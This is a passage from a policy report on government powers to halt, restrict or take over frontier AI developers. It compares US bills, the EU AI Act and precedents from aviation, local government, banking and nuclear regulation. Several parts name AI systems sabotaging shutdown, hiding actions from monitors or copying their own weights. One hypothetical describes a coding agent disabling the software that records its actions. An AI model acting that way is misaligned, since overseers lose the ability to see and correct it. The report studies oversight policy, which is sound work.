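The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would replace this kind of improvisation with a statutory procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, its release or its internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could apply only to certain users or purposes, or only while a specified safeguard was missing.

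The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. He would normally have to give the company notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger was too imminent for that, he would have to explain why in writing. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days. To continue beyond that, he would need to issue a final order with a written finding that gave the facts and his reasons. A final order would last up to 90 days, and he could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

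Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it and describe any repair that could remove the danger, so a halt would often include a corrective order. The Secretary would have to lift the restriction once the company met those conditions, and answer any request to lift it within 14 days, rights that Anthropic did not have in June.

The bill gives officials less power to deal with ordinary faults. Licensed verifiers would have procedures for prescribing corrective action, and developers that broke the bill's rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But the Secretary could restrict a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the LessWrong forum, complains that the government would learn a lot but could act only on large events. It points out that three of the four kinds of incident that developers must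 report require no harm.

The threshold may be lower than it sounds, however. The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same cutoffs of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of damage. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" risk of that kind. Under a literal reading, the risk has to be present or impending, but the harm could be years away. A model that gave useful, non-public help with biological weapons might qualify on the day its developer finished training it. A court might well read "imminent" more strictly, but Congress could settle the question by specifying whether the risk or the harm must be imminent.

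Another clause would make this procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block any other attempt. Trahan had complained in June that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the newest models. The clause would make that harder but might not prevent it, because it applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the official's reason. The Commerce Department could say it was keeping sensitive technology from foreigners, and a judge would have to decide whether that was its real reason.

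Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released a summary of the new version but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The changes would leave stronger state laws in place, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to them by 1 December.

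Two other members of the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, and their bill focuses on loss of control. Anadolu Agency reports that the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after events such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring systems, pursuing a goal its developer never intended, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage would also qualify. Most of these events would qualify without causing harm, so officials could intervene much earlier than under a strict reading of the FRONTIER Act.

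The order would have to be proportionate. The Secretary might first tell the company to limit access to the model, cut its computing power or disable one capability, and order suspension or full shutdown only if the danger warranted it. The Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and the company's records, and confirm what it had done. Officials could audit or visit the company to check.

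The bill would also require developers to build and maintain working controls to block users, disable capabilities and shut a model down, so that they could comply with orders. They might have to move services that depend on the model to a backup. The backup provision is sensible, because being able to shut down a model is little use if that would also take down a hospital's records system.

But the Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if a company offers it to outside users, it earns at least $500 million a year, and it took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A prototype in training would probably fall outside it. The emergency powers also mostly concern behaviour outside structured tests. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted the bill, yet Anadolu Agency notes that the incident might not have triggered it. This is a serious flaw for anyone worried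 about internal use, because a model can do damage long before it has customers.

ARI's blueprint covers internal use and sets a much shorter time limit on government orders. Senior officials in offices named in the statute could order an immediate halt, require specific safeguards or recall a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court conducted a fast review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a further fixed period. To win the extension, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI expects officials to need this power rarely, because each developer's own framework would already state when it must stop.

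The two newest proposals are still outlines or recommendations. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would provide for civil penalties and an emergency power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

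According to CalMatters, California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends letting state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. This gives the company the chance to act first, which fits the central-local model well. It would help less when a company is willing to act but hasn't noticed the danger, unless officials could first tell it to act and treat delay as refusal. The report also recommends that developers demonstrate they can shut their models down, because a company may otherwise not discover that its switch doesn't work until it needs it.

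Random Lengths News reports that California would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement. Such a cap would be a standing limit on how companies do research, which is much more intrusive than switching off one model for a month. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with legislators on what he calls "real shutdown authority".

None of the American proposals is law. Any federal bill not passed before the present Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because Democrats will control Congress while Trump remains president.

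The table compares the EU's powers with three of the American proposals.

| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Systemic risk for mitigation; "necessary and appropriate" for restriction or recall | Imminent catastrophic risk | Listed losses of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | Present or imminent severe harm |
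| Standard of evidence | "Serious and substantiated concern" for mitigation; no separate standard for recall | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Secretary determines that a listed incident has occurred | Substantial evidence, once the case is in court |
| Who signs | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Senior officials in offices that the statute names |
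| Lighter measures first | Possible but optional | A chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close | Order must be proportionate | Possible; officials can order specific safeguards |
| Duration | No fixed limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No limit reported | 72 hours, longer only if the government goes to court |
| Court review | In the EU courts | Only after a final order, apart from constitutional claims | Appeals court in Washington, while the order stays in force | Within days, because the government must ask for an extension |
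| Penalty | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $10 million per violation per day; prison for wilful violations | Up to $20 million a day | No figure proposed |

The daily penalties are small compared with the cost of a halt. The developer in the earlier deterrence example would lose about $129 million in revenue for each day it stopped. If it considered only money and officials counted one violation a day, it would rather pay a daily penalty of $10 million or even $20 million than stop. The FRONTIER Act has better deterrents than its fine. Once the attorney general shows that a company has broken an order, a court must compel it to obey, and anyone who wilfully breaks the order or directs others to break it could go to prison for up to ten years. Executives who might willingly spend shareholders' money on fines are unlikely to accept going to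 prison themselves.

### One incident under two bills

Suppose a developer earns well over $500 million a year selling a coding agent. Its monitoring staff discover that for three days the agent has been switching off the software that records its actions, apparently because the recording slowed it down. They find no damage, but nobody knows what the agent did while the software was off. The company wants to keep selling the agent during the investigation.

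Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would have a clear basis to act, because the Act lists subverting a monitoring mechanism as a trigger. But they might not learn of the incident right away, because the company would have 15 days to report it. If it reported at once, the Secretary of Homeland Security might order it to stop the agent from working unattended but let customers use it with a person approving each step. The company could ask him to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to the appeals court, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

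Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to report much sooner, within 72 hours, if the event counted as a loss of control. The Secretary of Commerce would then have a harder decision, because to issue an order he would have to determine that an agent which had hurt nobody presented an imminent catastrophic risk. He might argue that the agent had evaded its developer's control and had access to the computers of thousands of businesses, so it could plausibly do more than $1 billion of damage. The company would reply that a program which avoids a slow logging tool is far from a catastrophe. Both positions seem reasonable, and some officials would probably decide not to issue an order.

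Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order banning unattended use until the company shows that the agent can no longer reach the recording software. The company receives the order on day 0. On day 4, it applies for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule by day 34. Meanwhile, its engineers make the repair, and on day 7 the company asks the Secretary to lift the order. He must answer by day 21.

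If he is satisfied with the repair, the incident ends without involving a judge. If he rejects it and confirms the order after the hearing, he might issue a final order on day 36, which could last until day 126. Unless the company had a constitutional objection, it would have to wait for that final order before asking a court to decide whether he had acted lawfully.

The Kill Switch Act therefore works better at the start of this incident, because it lets officials impose a modest restriction without predicting a disaster. The FRONTIER Act works better at the end, because the company knows what it must fix and when it must get an answer. A law could easily combine the Kill Switch Act's triggers and proportionate measures with the FRONTIER Act's written conditions for release.

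### How much evidence a halt should need

Lawyers would call a hearing and a judge due process, and officials facing an emergency might call them delay. The conflict is less severe than it sounds, because a halt can come first and the judge soon after. How soon depends on how the cost of a mistake grows with time. A simple calculation helps. If only money mattered, a halt would be worthwhile when

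p × D > d × r

where p is the chance that the halt prevents a disaster, D is the damage the disaster would do, d is the number of days the halt lasts, and r is what it costs per day.

For the developer that earns $129 million a day, a 72-hour halt costs about $390 million. If a possible disaster would cost $50 billion, the halt would be worthwhile if it had more than about a 0.8 per cent chance of preventing it. A 45-day halt costs about $5.8 billion and would need a chance of nearly 12 per cent. Adding a 90-day final order raises the total cost to about $17.4 billion and the required chance to about 35 per cent.

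These figures are illustrative. Nobody can estimate p confidently for an AI model, and lost revenue leaves out the lives at stake and the costs to customers. But whatever the exact numbers, weak evidence can justify a halt of a few days, and officials should need better evidence to prolong it. The calculation also shows the value of lighter measures. If officials disable a capability that brings in only a tenth of the revenue, the cost per day falls by nine tenths, and they can act on much weaker evidence.

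By this reasoning, the FRONTIER Act lets a provisional order last too long. The company can obtain a hearing, but the Secretary or someone he appoints conducts it, and for up to 45 days no court can review whether his evidence is sound. That is longer than the whole dispute over Anthropic's models lasted. The bill would require him to send Congress a copy of each provisional order within three days, but to publish only final orders. A Secretary who wanted to hurt a company could do so for 45 days without a judge reviewing his reasons, and then let the order lapse.

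ARI's 72-hour limit deals with this problem better. The government must promptly put its evidence before a court, and a dangerous model stays off after the third day as long as officials have filed their request. The substantial evidence requirement is not very demanding in American law, where it generally means evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. A judge might still struggle to assess tests that experts disagree about, and might defer to the government out of caution. The court could appoint an independent technical adviser, but the adviser would need time to study the model.

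Under a three-day limit, officials would also need almost immediate access to the test results, the company's incident report and someone who understood both. An agency with no examiners inside the company might file a weak case and lose, or avoid issuing the order for fear of losing. The supervision that Wills proposes would make short halts more practical, because examiners would already know the model and the people responsible for it.

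### Copies that a halt cannot reach

A halt works only on copies of a model that the developer controls. Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. A thief may also have taken a copy, or the model may have copied itself to another computer. Switching off the developer's servers does not stop these copies or remove any malicious program an agent has already left on someone else's machine.

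The FRONTIER Act extends its orders as far as a law reasonably can. An order would cover modified versions of the model and later models that learned substantially from it, and it would bind anyone who knowingly worked with the company to evade it. But it would have little practical effect on someone abroad who had already downloaded the weights. The EU's power of recall has the same limit. Unlike a carmaker recalling cars, a developer often doesn't know who has its weights, and anyone who returned a copy could keep another.

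Publishing a model's weights deserves a stricter check than selling access to it, because officials can order a company to stop selling access but can't undo publication. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a substantial change to a model, so the developer would have to publish a new report on the model's risks. But the developer could publish the report on the same day as the weights, leaving officials no time to stop the release. An AI regulator could require companies to get its consent before publishing a highly capable model's weights, as Britain's nuclear inspectors can for a stage of work at a plant, and rely on halts for models that remain on a company's own computers.

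## Taking a decision away from a firm, and giving it back

An emergency halt stops one model, but the people who misjudged that model still run the company and will decide about the next one. If a developer has skipped its tests several times and ignored two corrective orders, officials may conclude that it can't be trusted to make such decisions for now. The authority might then take over one type of decision, a set of functions or the whole firm.

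Takeover is a stronger intervention than prior consent. Under prior consent, the developer's own staff test the model and argue that it is safe, and the regulator approves or refuses. After a takeover, officials or their appointee check the model's safety themselves.

### One decision: Boeing's airworthiness certificates

Every new airliner in the United States needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft is safe to operate. The law makes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for issuing these certificates, but for years Boeing employees issued most of them on the agency's behalf. The FAA delegates because it lacks the resources to do all the work itself. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* lets the head of the FAA delegate inspection and certification to qualified private people, and withdraw the delegation at any time for any reason he considers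 appropriate.

Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Some Boeing employees acted on the agency's behalf, but the arrangements there did not make them independent enough of the company.

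On 26 November 2019 the FAA told Boeing that only government inspectors would issue certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. One reason, Fortune (2019) reported, was that Boeing had kept building the plane while it was grounded, which created a larger backlog than the FAA had foreseen when it delegated the work. In its letter, quoted in AIN's *FAA To Take Full Control of Max Airworthiness Certification* (2019), the FAA said it would keep the authority until Boeing had "fully functional quality control and verification processes", stable delivery processes, and production that met every regulatory standard. In February 2022 the FAA also took over certificates for the 787 because of production defects.

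This was a narrow intervention. Boeing still designed, built and sold its aircraft, and its employees kept their other delegated tasks. The FAA had not taken over the decision that went wrong with MCAS. The fault was in the approved design, so checking whether a finished aircraft matched that design would not have found it. Congress dealt with design separately in 2020. Except in routine cases, if a system's failure could be catastrophic, the FAA must now check the assumptions about how people will behave before delegating the finding that the system meets the safety standards. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake. If a developer's tests for dangerous abilities are poor, having an official sign the release form in place of the company's safety officer won't help much.

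The FAA still had a good reason to take over the final inspection. Boeing can't deliver an aircraft without the certificate, so FAA managers thought Boeing's inspectors were most likely to come under pressure at that point. Boeing had been able to present an aircraft to its own inspectors at any time, even when little time was left before delivery. When the FAA took over, it made Boeing book inspections in advance.

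### How Boeing got the decision back

The 2019 letter included no criteria for judging whether Boeing had met its conditions, although the conditions sounded demanding. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) reports that auditors later asked the FAA for its criteria for returning the authority. The agency said it had some but couldn't produce them, and referred the auditors to Boeing's own approach to showing that production was stable.

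In August 2023, after more than 900 inspections, FAA officials began a request to return the authority for the 737 and the 787. The official who drafted it said quality had steadily improved. But the auditors analysed that official's data on the 737 and found that the average number of problems per inspection had risen by about 0.09 a month, or nearly three from December 2020 to July 2023. The FAA had carried out only three inspections of the 787 before it started the request.

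The officials also didn't know that another FAA team was investigating complaints of pressure on Boeing's inspectors. Boeing had reported 34 such complaints. The FAA had closed 14, and the other 20 had been under review for more than 454 days on average.

Senior officials had not yet approved the request when, on 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft two months earlier, apparently without bolts that should have held the panel in place. At that time only FAA employees could issue certificates for the 737, so the FAA had certified this aircraft itself, but taking over the final check had not made up for poor control earlier in production.

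The auditors recommended specific, measurable criteria for returning the authority, and the FAA agreed. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA listed indicators including stable production, less "traveled work" (jobs finished later in assembly than planned) and better control of changes. A company can learn from such a list what officials will measure, but it would still need to know what level they consider good enough.

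FAA managers who wanted to return the authority had reasonably argued that they could not tell whether Boeing had protected its inspectors from pressure until those inspectors were working again. The agency eventually solved this with a trial. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, the agency saw similar production problems in Boeing's weeks and its own, and it returned the authority in full on 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

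The trial was a good test of whether Boeing's inspectors were more lenient than the government's, because both checked aircraft from the same factories over the same months. It could not show that either group would catch a hidden fault like the missing bolts. Boeing also knew it was being tested, so its managers had an unusually strong reason not to interfere with the inspectors. The FAA has said it will keep auditing production.

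An AI regulator that had taken over decisions about internal use could copy this design by letting the company decide about every second model, while officials reviewed all of them, and comparing the results. But developers release far fewer models than Boeing builds aircraft, so the comparison would take longer or prove less. The company and the regulator could instead each assess every model, without seeing the other's answer until both had finished.

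Certification was the government's job in the first place, so the FAA could stop delegating it. An AI regulator would need a statute that let it take away the decision to use a new AI model, because that decision belongs to the company.

### A set of functions: Rotherham council

English law has such a statute for local government. Section 15 of the Local Government Act 1999 applies when a minister is satisfied that a council is failing in its "best value" duty, broadly a duty to keep improving how it works. The minister can order a review, an inquiry or any action needed to put things right. He can also direct that he or someone he nominates will exercise particular functions, and the council must then follow that person's instructions and give whatever help they need. The council must have a chance to respond first, unless the matter is urgent, in which case the minister must later explain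 why he did not wait. A court can enforce the direction.

Rotherham, a town in South Yorkshire, shows the whole process. In 2014 an inquiry by Alexis Jay estimated that abusers had sexually exploited about 1,400 children there over sixteen years, and found that the council and police had failed to act. The government sent Louise Casey to inspect the council, and in February 2015 she reported failings throughout its culture and services. The minister proposed to intervene, consulted for three weeks, and then appointed five commissioners who started immediately, according to the UK government's *Rotherham commissioners confirmed*.

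The commissioners took over all the council's executive functions and licensing. One ran the council full-time for the first year, and another took charge of children's social care. Councillors kept their seats but lost most of their decision-making power. The Rotherham Commissioner Team's *Lessons Learnt* says nobody had done this to a council of its kind before.

The five commissioners could not make every decision in an organisation that ran schools, roads and care homes, but at first staff tended to pass everything upwards. The commissioners therefore kept the council's existing rules on which decisions staff could make, and concentrated on strategy, appointments and the services that had failed. They also included councillors in their discussions of decisions, because councillors would eventually have to make such decisions themselves again.

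From the start, the commissioners told the council how it would get its powers back. They would return a function once it met four tests:

- The service was good enough and had no serious problems with value for money.
- It had capable managers, a definition of good service and a plan to improve.
- A peer review or other outside check had confirmed its quality.
- The commissioners thought that councillors were ready to take charge of it.

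The UK government returned about 30 per cent of functions to Rotherham council in February 2016, a year after the takeover, including libraries, housing and highway maintenance. The commissioners kept children's social care, adult social care and licensing because the risks were still high, according to the government's *Limited powers returned to Rotherham council* (2016). Licensing went back that December, and further functions in March and September 2017. For one of these later transfers, the government planned to let a commissioner veto the council's decisions on some of the returned services. This gave councillors practice while someone could still stop a bad decision.

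The commissioners' workload fell as the council recovered. They worked 448 days in the first year, not counting the full-time managing director, then 248 and 114 in the next two years. They expected to need about 40 more days to finish.

Before leaving, the commissioners arranged an independent "health check" covering ten subjects, such as the competence of the council's leaders and its ability to manage risk. Children's services also had a successful inspection by Ofsted, the national inspectorate. In September 2018 the minister returned all remaining functions on condition that the council commission another independent review, according to the UK government's *James Brokenshire removes commissioners from Rotherham council after 3-year intervention* (2018). The UK government's *Rotherham intervention* (2019) reports that the council submitted this review the following February and that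 the intervention formally ended on 31 March 2019.

Much of this account comes from the commissioners, who had reason to describe their own work as a success. The Ofsted inspection is better evidence, because Ofsted did not run the services it was judging. But we can't tell from one council's recovery how much of the improvement came from the takeover and how much from new managers, extra attention or the shock of the scandal. The UK government still uses the same section of the Act, for example in the *Spelthorne Borough Council Directions* (2025), issued to a council in Surrey.

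An AI developer would, equivalently, hand over safety testing, security and decisions on internal use, and keep its research, products and sales. An appointee could return security first if it was sound, and keep control of internal use until the company had made several good decisions subject to a veto. These functions would be harder to separate than Rotherham's. A library can run well while social care is failing, but a developer's researchers use the same models, computers and staff that the appointee would be trying to control.

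### The whole firm: banks and nuclear plants

Bank regulators take over whole companies fairly often. They may do so because a bank lacks capital, cannot pay its debts or is dangerously managed. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally becomes the receiver and acquires the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers. Under conservatorship, a milder arrangement, an official keeps the bank running to preserve its value and might in principle hand it back.

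Silicon Valley Bank shows how quickly a receiver can act. The FDIC became the bank's receiver when it closed on a Friday in March 2023. Over the weekend the government announced that it would protect all deposits, including those above the insurance limit. By Monday the FDIC had moved the deposits and most of the assets into a temporary "bridge bank" and put Tim Mayopoulos, a former head of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, in charge. It had also offered employees 45 days' work at one and a half times their pay. Two weeks later First Citizens, another bank, agreed to buy most of the business.

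The old owners got nothing back from the receiver, as is usual in receivership. A bank's services return to private hands, but not to the people who lost control of it. Conservatorship leaves open the possibility of returning control to the firm, but it can last so long that this possibility means little. The government put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship in September 2008, and both were still there sixteen years later.

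Nuclear law provides a power closer to what an AI regulator might need, because its trigger is safety rather than debt. Under section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC can revoke a plant's licence. If it finds the case extremely important to national security or public health and safety, it may enter and operate the plant before going through the usual administrative procedures. If the public needs a plant whose licence has been revoked, section 188 lets the NRC order that it keep operating until the need ends or someone holds a new licence. In both cases the government must fairly compensate the owner for using the plant.

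The NRC seems never to have run a commercial power station in this way. It would probably need the owner's staff to do so, because reactor operators hold personal licences for particular plants, and NRC inspectors are trained to check operators' work, not to do it. The power may still be useful as a last resort for a plant that nobody can safely abandon, because even a reactor that has shut down needs cooling.

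| | Boeing's certificates | Rotherham council | Failed American bank | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | One type of decision | All executive functions, then fewer | The whole company | The whole plant |
| Trigger | FAA judges that it should no longer delegate | Failure in the best value duty | Insolvency, too little capital or unsafe management | Revoked licence or an extreme threat to safety or security |
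| Legal instrument | Withdrawal of delegation | Minister's direction | Appointment of a receiver or conservator | Commission's order |
| Who then decides | Government inspectors | Commissioners | Usually the FDIC or managers it appoints | NRC or whoever operates the plant for it |
| Condition for return | Stable production, then a trial on alternating weeks | Four tests for each function and outside reviews | Usually none for the old owners; a buyer takes over | No further public need, or a new licence |

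### What taking over an AI developer would require

Suppose the developer that kept skipping its two weeks of tests now uses a model across its research division, and evidence emerges that its managers concealed dangerous results. Officials who wanted to replace those managers would first need legal authority. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and ARI's blueprint let officials restrict or stop a model, but leave the company to carry out the order. An American president could not safely rely on a general claim of emergency. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress.

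Nationalisation would be different from a temporary takeover. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would become deeply involved in a national effort to build the most advanced AI, but he did not set out a procedure for taking over a failing developer and handing it back. A law written for that purpose would have to state which safety conditions trigger a takeover, what powers the appointee has, how long the takeover can last and what the owners receive.

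British special administration is a useful model for some of this. When certain essential companies become insolvent, a court can appoint an administrator whose first duty is to keep the service going. The energy supplier Bulb entered special administration in November 2021 with about 1.5 million customers, and the government funded it until a rival, Octopus, took it over the next year. But insolvency triggers this process, and a dangerous AI developer might be extremely profitable.

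The appointee would also need people who could run the company's systems. In Rotherham, Lincolnshire County Council lent experienced staff and a children's commissioner. Councils can share good practice without losing business to each other, but staff lent by a rival AI developer would learn the company's most valuable secrets, and the rival might benefit if the company never recovered. Government examiners or independent evaluators who already worked inside the company would be better candidates, though a handful of them could not run a training cluster. Most of the work would have to stay with the company's own employees, as it did with the council's in Rotherham.

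Those employees might leave. During OpenAI's boardroom crisis of November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft, although the board had full legal authority to dismiss him. A government appointee would have less goodwill among staff. The FDIC's extra pay is a sensible precedent, but time and a half may not keep an AI researcher who has large shareholdings and offers from rivals. It would help if the staff trusted the appointee, and some safety staff might welcome one. But officials should assume that many of the best researchers will leave, and should be able to make the company safe without them, which is much easier than keeping it at the frontier.

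The weights need protection from the first hour of a takeover, because new accounts, unfamiliar faces and angry people with passwords make theft easier. The safest course is probably to leave the weights where they are, freeze permission to copy them, and require two people to approve any access. The appointee may also need to control the company's cloud accounts, because a provider could otherwise keep following the dismissed managers' instructions.

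If the company's own models write its software and monitor its systems, an appointee who distrusts those models can't rely on the company's ordinary tools to find out what is going on. Banking has no real counterpart to this problem. The appointee might have to switch the models off and run the company with older software and fewer people, so he should have a tested list of the systems that can operate without them.

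Customers would expect service to continue, and some of them might be hospitals or power companies. The appointee could keep offering an older model that examiners considered safe while withholding the suspect one. This is easier than keeping a bank open, since customers won't all rush to withdraw their money. But businesses that fear a permanent shutdown will start moving to competitors. The lost revenue would make it harder to pay staff and computing bills, so the appointee would need public money or a fund that developers had paid into beforehand.

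Someone must eventually take over from the appointee. The owners could regain the company with new managers and a period under veto. A rival could buy it, but there are only a few frontier developers, so a sale would reduce competition and might give the dangerous model to a company with safety problems of its own. The government could wind the business down and either store the weights securely or destroy them. Destroying them would remove one risk, but it would also eliminate evidence about what went wrong and perhaps a means of understanding copies that have already escaped.

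A takeover would be too complicated to plan well in a weekend. Since the financial crisis, American law has required the largest banks to write plans for their own failure, known as living wills. An AI developer could be required to keep a similar plan, naming the staff and suppliers it can't operate without, the customers who need a backup, and the steps for transferring control of its accounts. Examiners could rehearse part of it each year. The plan would be useful even without a takeover, because the same problems would arise if the company went bankrupt or lost its leaders in a boardroom fight.

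### Whether takeover would deter anyone

A developer might reasonably doubt that officials would ever take it over. The officials would be seizing a company whose products millions of people use, with no guarantee that they could run it, and politicians would blame them for whatever went wrong.

The doubt matters less when the loss is enormous. In the earlier deterrence example, complying cost $50 million and officials had a 20 per cent chance of noticing a violation. If the owners stood to lose a company worth $500 billion, they would comply as long as they thought a detected violation had more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending in takeover. But this assumes that they would receive no compensation. Bank shareholders lose everything because their shares are usually worthless by the time of a takeover. The owners of a solvent AI developer would probably be entitled to compensation, as nuclear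 owners are, and if they received the company's full value, they would lose very little money. The threat would then fall mainly on managers, who could lose their jobs and reputations.

A threat to take over one decision is much more credible, since the FAA did this to one of the country's largest exporters for more than six years. But a takeover costs the company less, which weakens it as a deterrent. If each week's delay costs the developer $25 million, and a takeover adds four weeks to each of its next three launches, the developer loses $300 million. With the same 20 per cent chance of detection, the prospect of that loss deters only if officials use the power in more than about 83 per cent of the cases they find. A regulator would therefore have to use it almost routinely, or rely on fines and halts for deterrence and reserve takeovers for protecting the public from a company that those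 measures have failed to change.

The concentration of power is probably a more serious objection than implausibility.

### The danger of concentrating power

A government that takes over a frontier developer gains control of systems that might help it conduct surveillance, break into computers or influence opinion. It already has police, courts and an army, so a takeover joins two kinds of power that were separate, and officials might find the models too useful to give back. Officials might also invent a safety problem at a company that had offended them, and a takeover would give them far more power over the company than the export controls of June 2026 did.

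Supporters of the power can reply that a reckless company with such systems also concentrates power, and that voters can't remove it. They can also point to the safeguards in Rotherham, where the commissioners published their interests, fees and expenses, held public meetings, and had an end date from the beginning. A law for AI developers could give control of the company to an independent appointee instead of a minister, forbid the government to use the models for its own purposes, and require a court to approve the takeover and any extension.

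These safeguards are worth having, but they depend on courts and officials obeying them when they would gain most by disobeying. They are easier to enforce when the power is narrow. An official who can only decide whether a model is ready for internal use never needs to possess the weights or direct what the model does. He can still abuse the position by refusing every request from a company he dislikes, but the company can challenge his written reasons in court, and the damage is mostly delay.

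That favours first giving a regulator the power to take over single decisions, with published tests for returning them to the firm. Taking over a set of safety functions would need stronger evidence and an independent appointee. Taking over the whole company is hard to justify unless a halt can't contain the danger, for instance because the managers won't carry one out or someone must keep securing the weights after the company collapses.

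## What studies of other industries show about the model's effects

The FAA denied Boeing the authority to make a decision for more than six years, but nobody can say how many defects this prevented, because there was no otherwise identical company that kept that authority throughout. The Rotherham and Silicon Valley Bank cases also lack such a comparison. Researchers have tested other parts of the central-local model more rigorously, in industries with hundreds or thousands of firms to compare.

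Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones is misleading, even with many firms. Regulators tend to send inspectors where they expect trouble, so inspected workplaces may have more accidents than others even if inspections help. If inspectors arrive after an unusually bad year, accidents will probably fall whatever the inspectors do. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), studies that match inspected workplaces with similar ones, or adjust for their differences statistically, can still be highly inaccurate. The best remedy is to choose at random which firms to inspect.

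### Making firms plan

Massachusetts was one of fourteen American states that made factories write plans for reducing toxic pollution. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared how pollution changed at about 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent more than the others. But the difference lasted only about six years after a state adopted its law.

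This is encouraging for management-based regulation, especially as some of these laws, including the one in Massachusetts, didn't require companies to carry out their plans. It is less clear why the effect faded. Plants may have found the cheap improvements first and had little left to find, or managers may have started copying the previous year's plan. Running out of improvements would be less worrying for AI developers, because new training methods keep creating new hazards to find. Copying would be a reason for examiners to read a developer's later safety frameworks as carefully as its first.

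The study's main weakness is that the states weren't chosen at random. A state that passes such a law may also have keener environmental officials or more public pressure on polluters. The plants reported their own releases, so some of the improvement could have come from changes in reporting rather than lower releases.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes to study their effects, and found strong evidence that the programmes can affect toxic releases. It also reported a significant effect from the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. This second result is less certain because a national law takes effect everywhere at once, which makes its effect hard to separate from those of other changes in the same years.

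### Inspecting workplaces at random

California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent.

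Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspections did no discernible damage to companies' survival, sales or credit ratings, and that the researchers had found no effect on employment or wages. The study had only about 400 workplaces in each group, so it could have missed a small loss of jobs, but it is good evidence against a large one.

Because inspections were assigned by lottery, this is some of the strongest evidence for any part of the central-local model. The same researchers later studied a federal programme that had also allocated some inspections at random, and estimated that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 9 per cent over the following five years. The two results are similar in size, which makes it less likely that the first was due to chance.

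It is still unclear why the inspections worked, because the comparison measures the combined effect of inspectors' advice, their power to issue fines, and managers' expectation of another visit. Workplace inspectors also know a good deal about what causes injuries. An inspector who finds a saw without a guard can order the company to fit one, but an examiner who finds a weak test for deception in an AI model may not know what a strong test would look like.

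### Letting officials choose whom to inspect

Random inspections did much less in Gujarat, the Indian state where researchers also ran the experiment on how auditors are paid. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspection at half of 960 industrial plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly.

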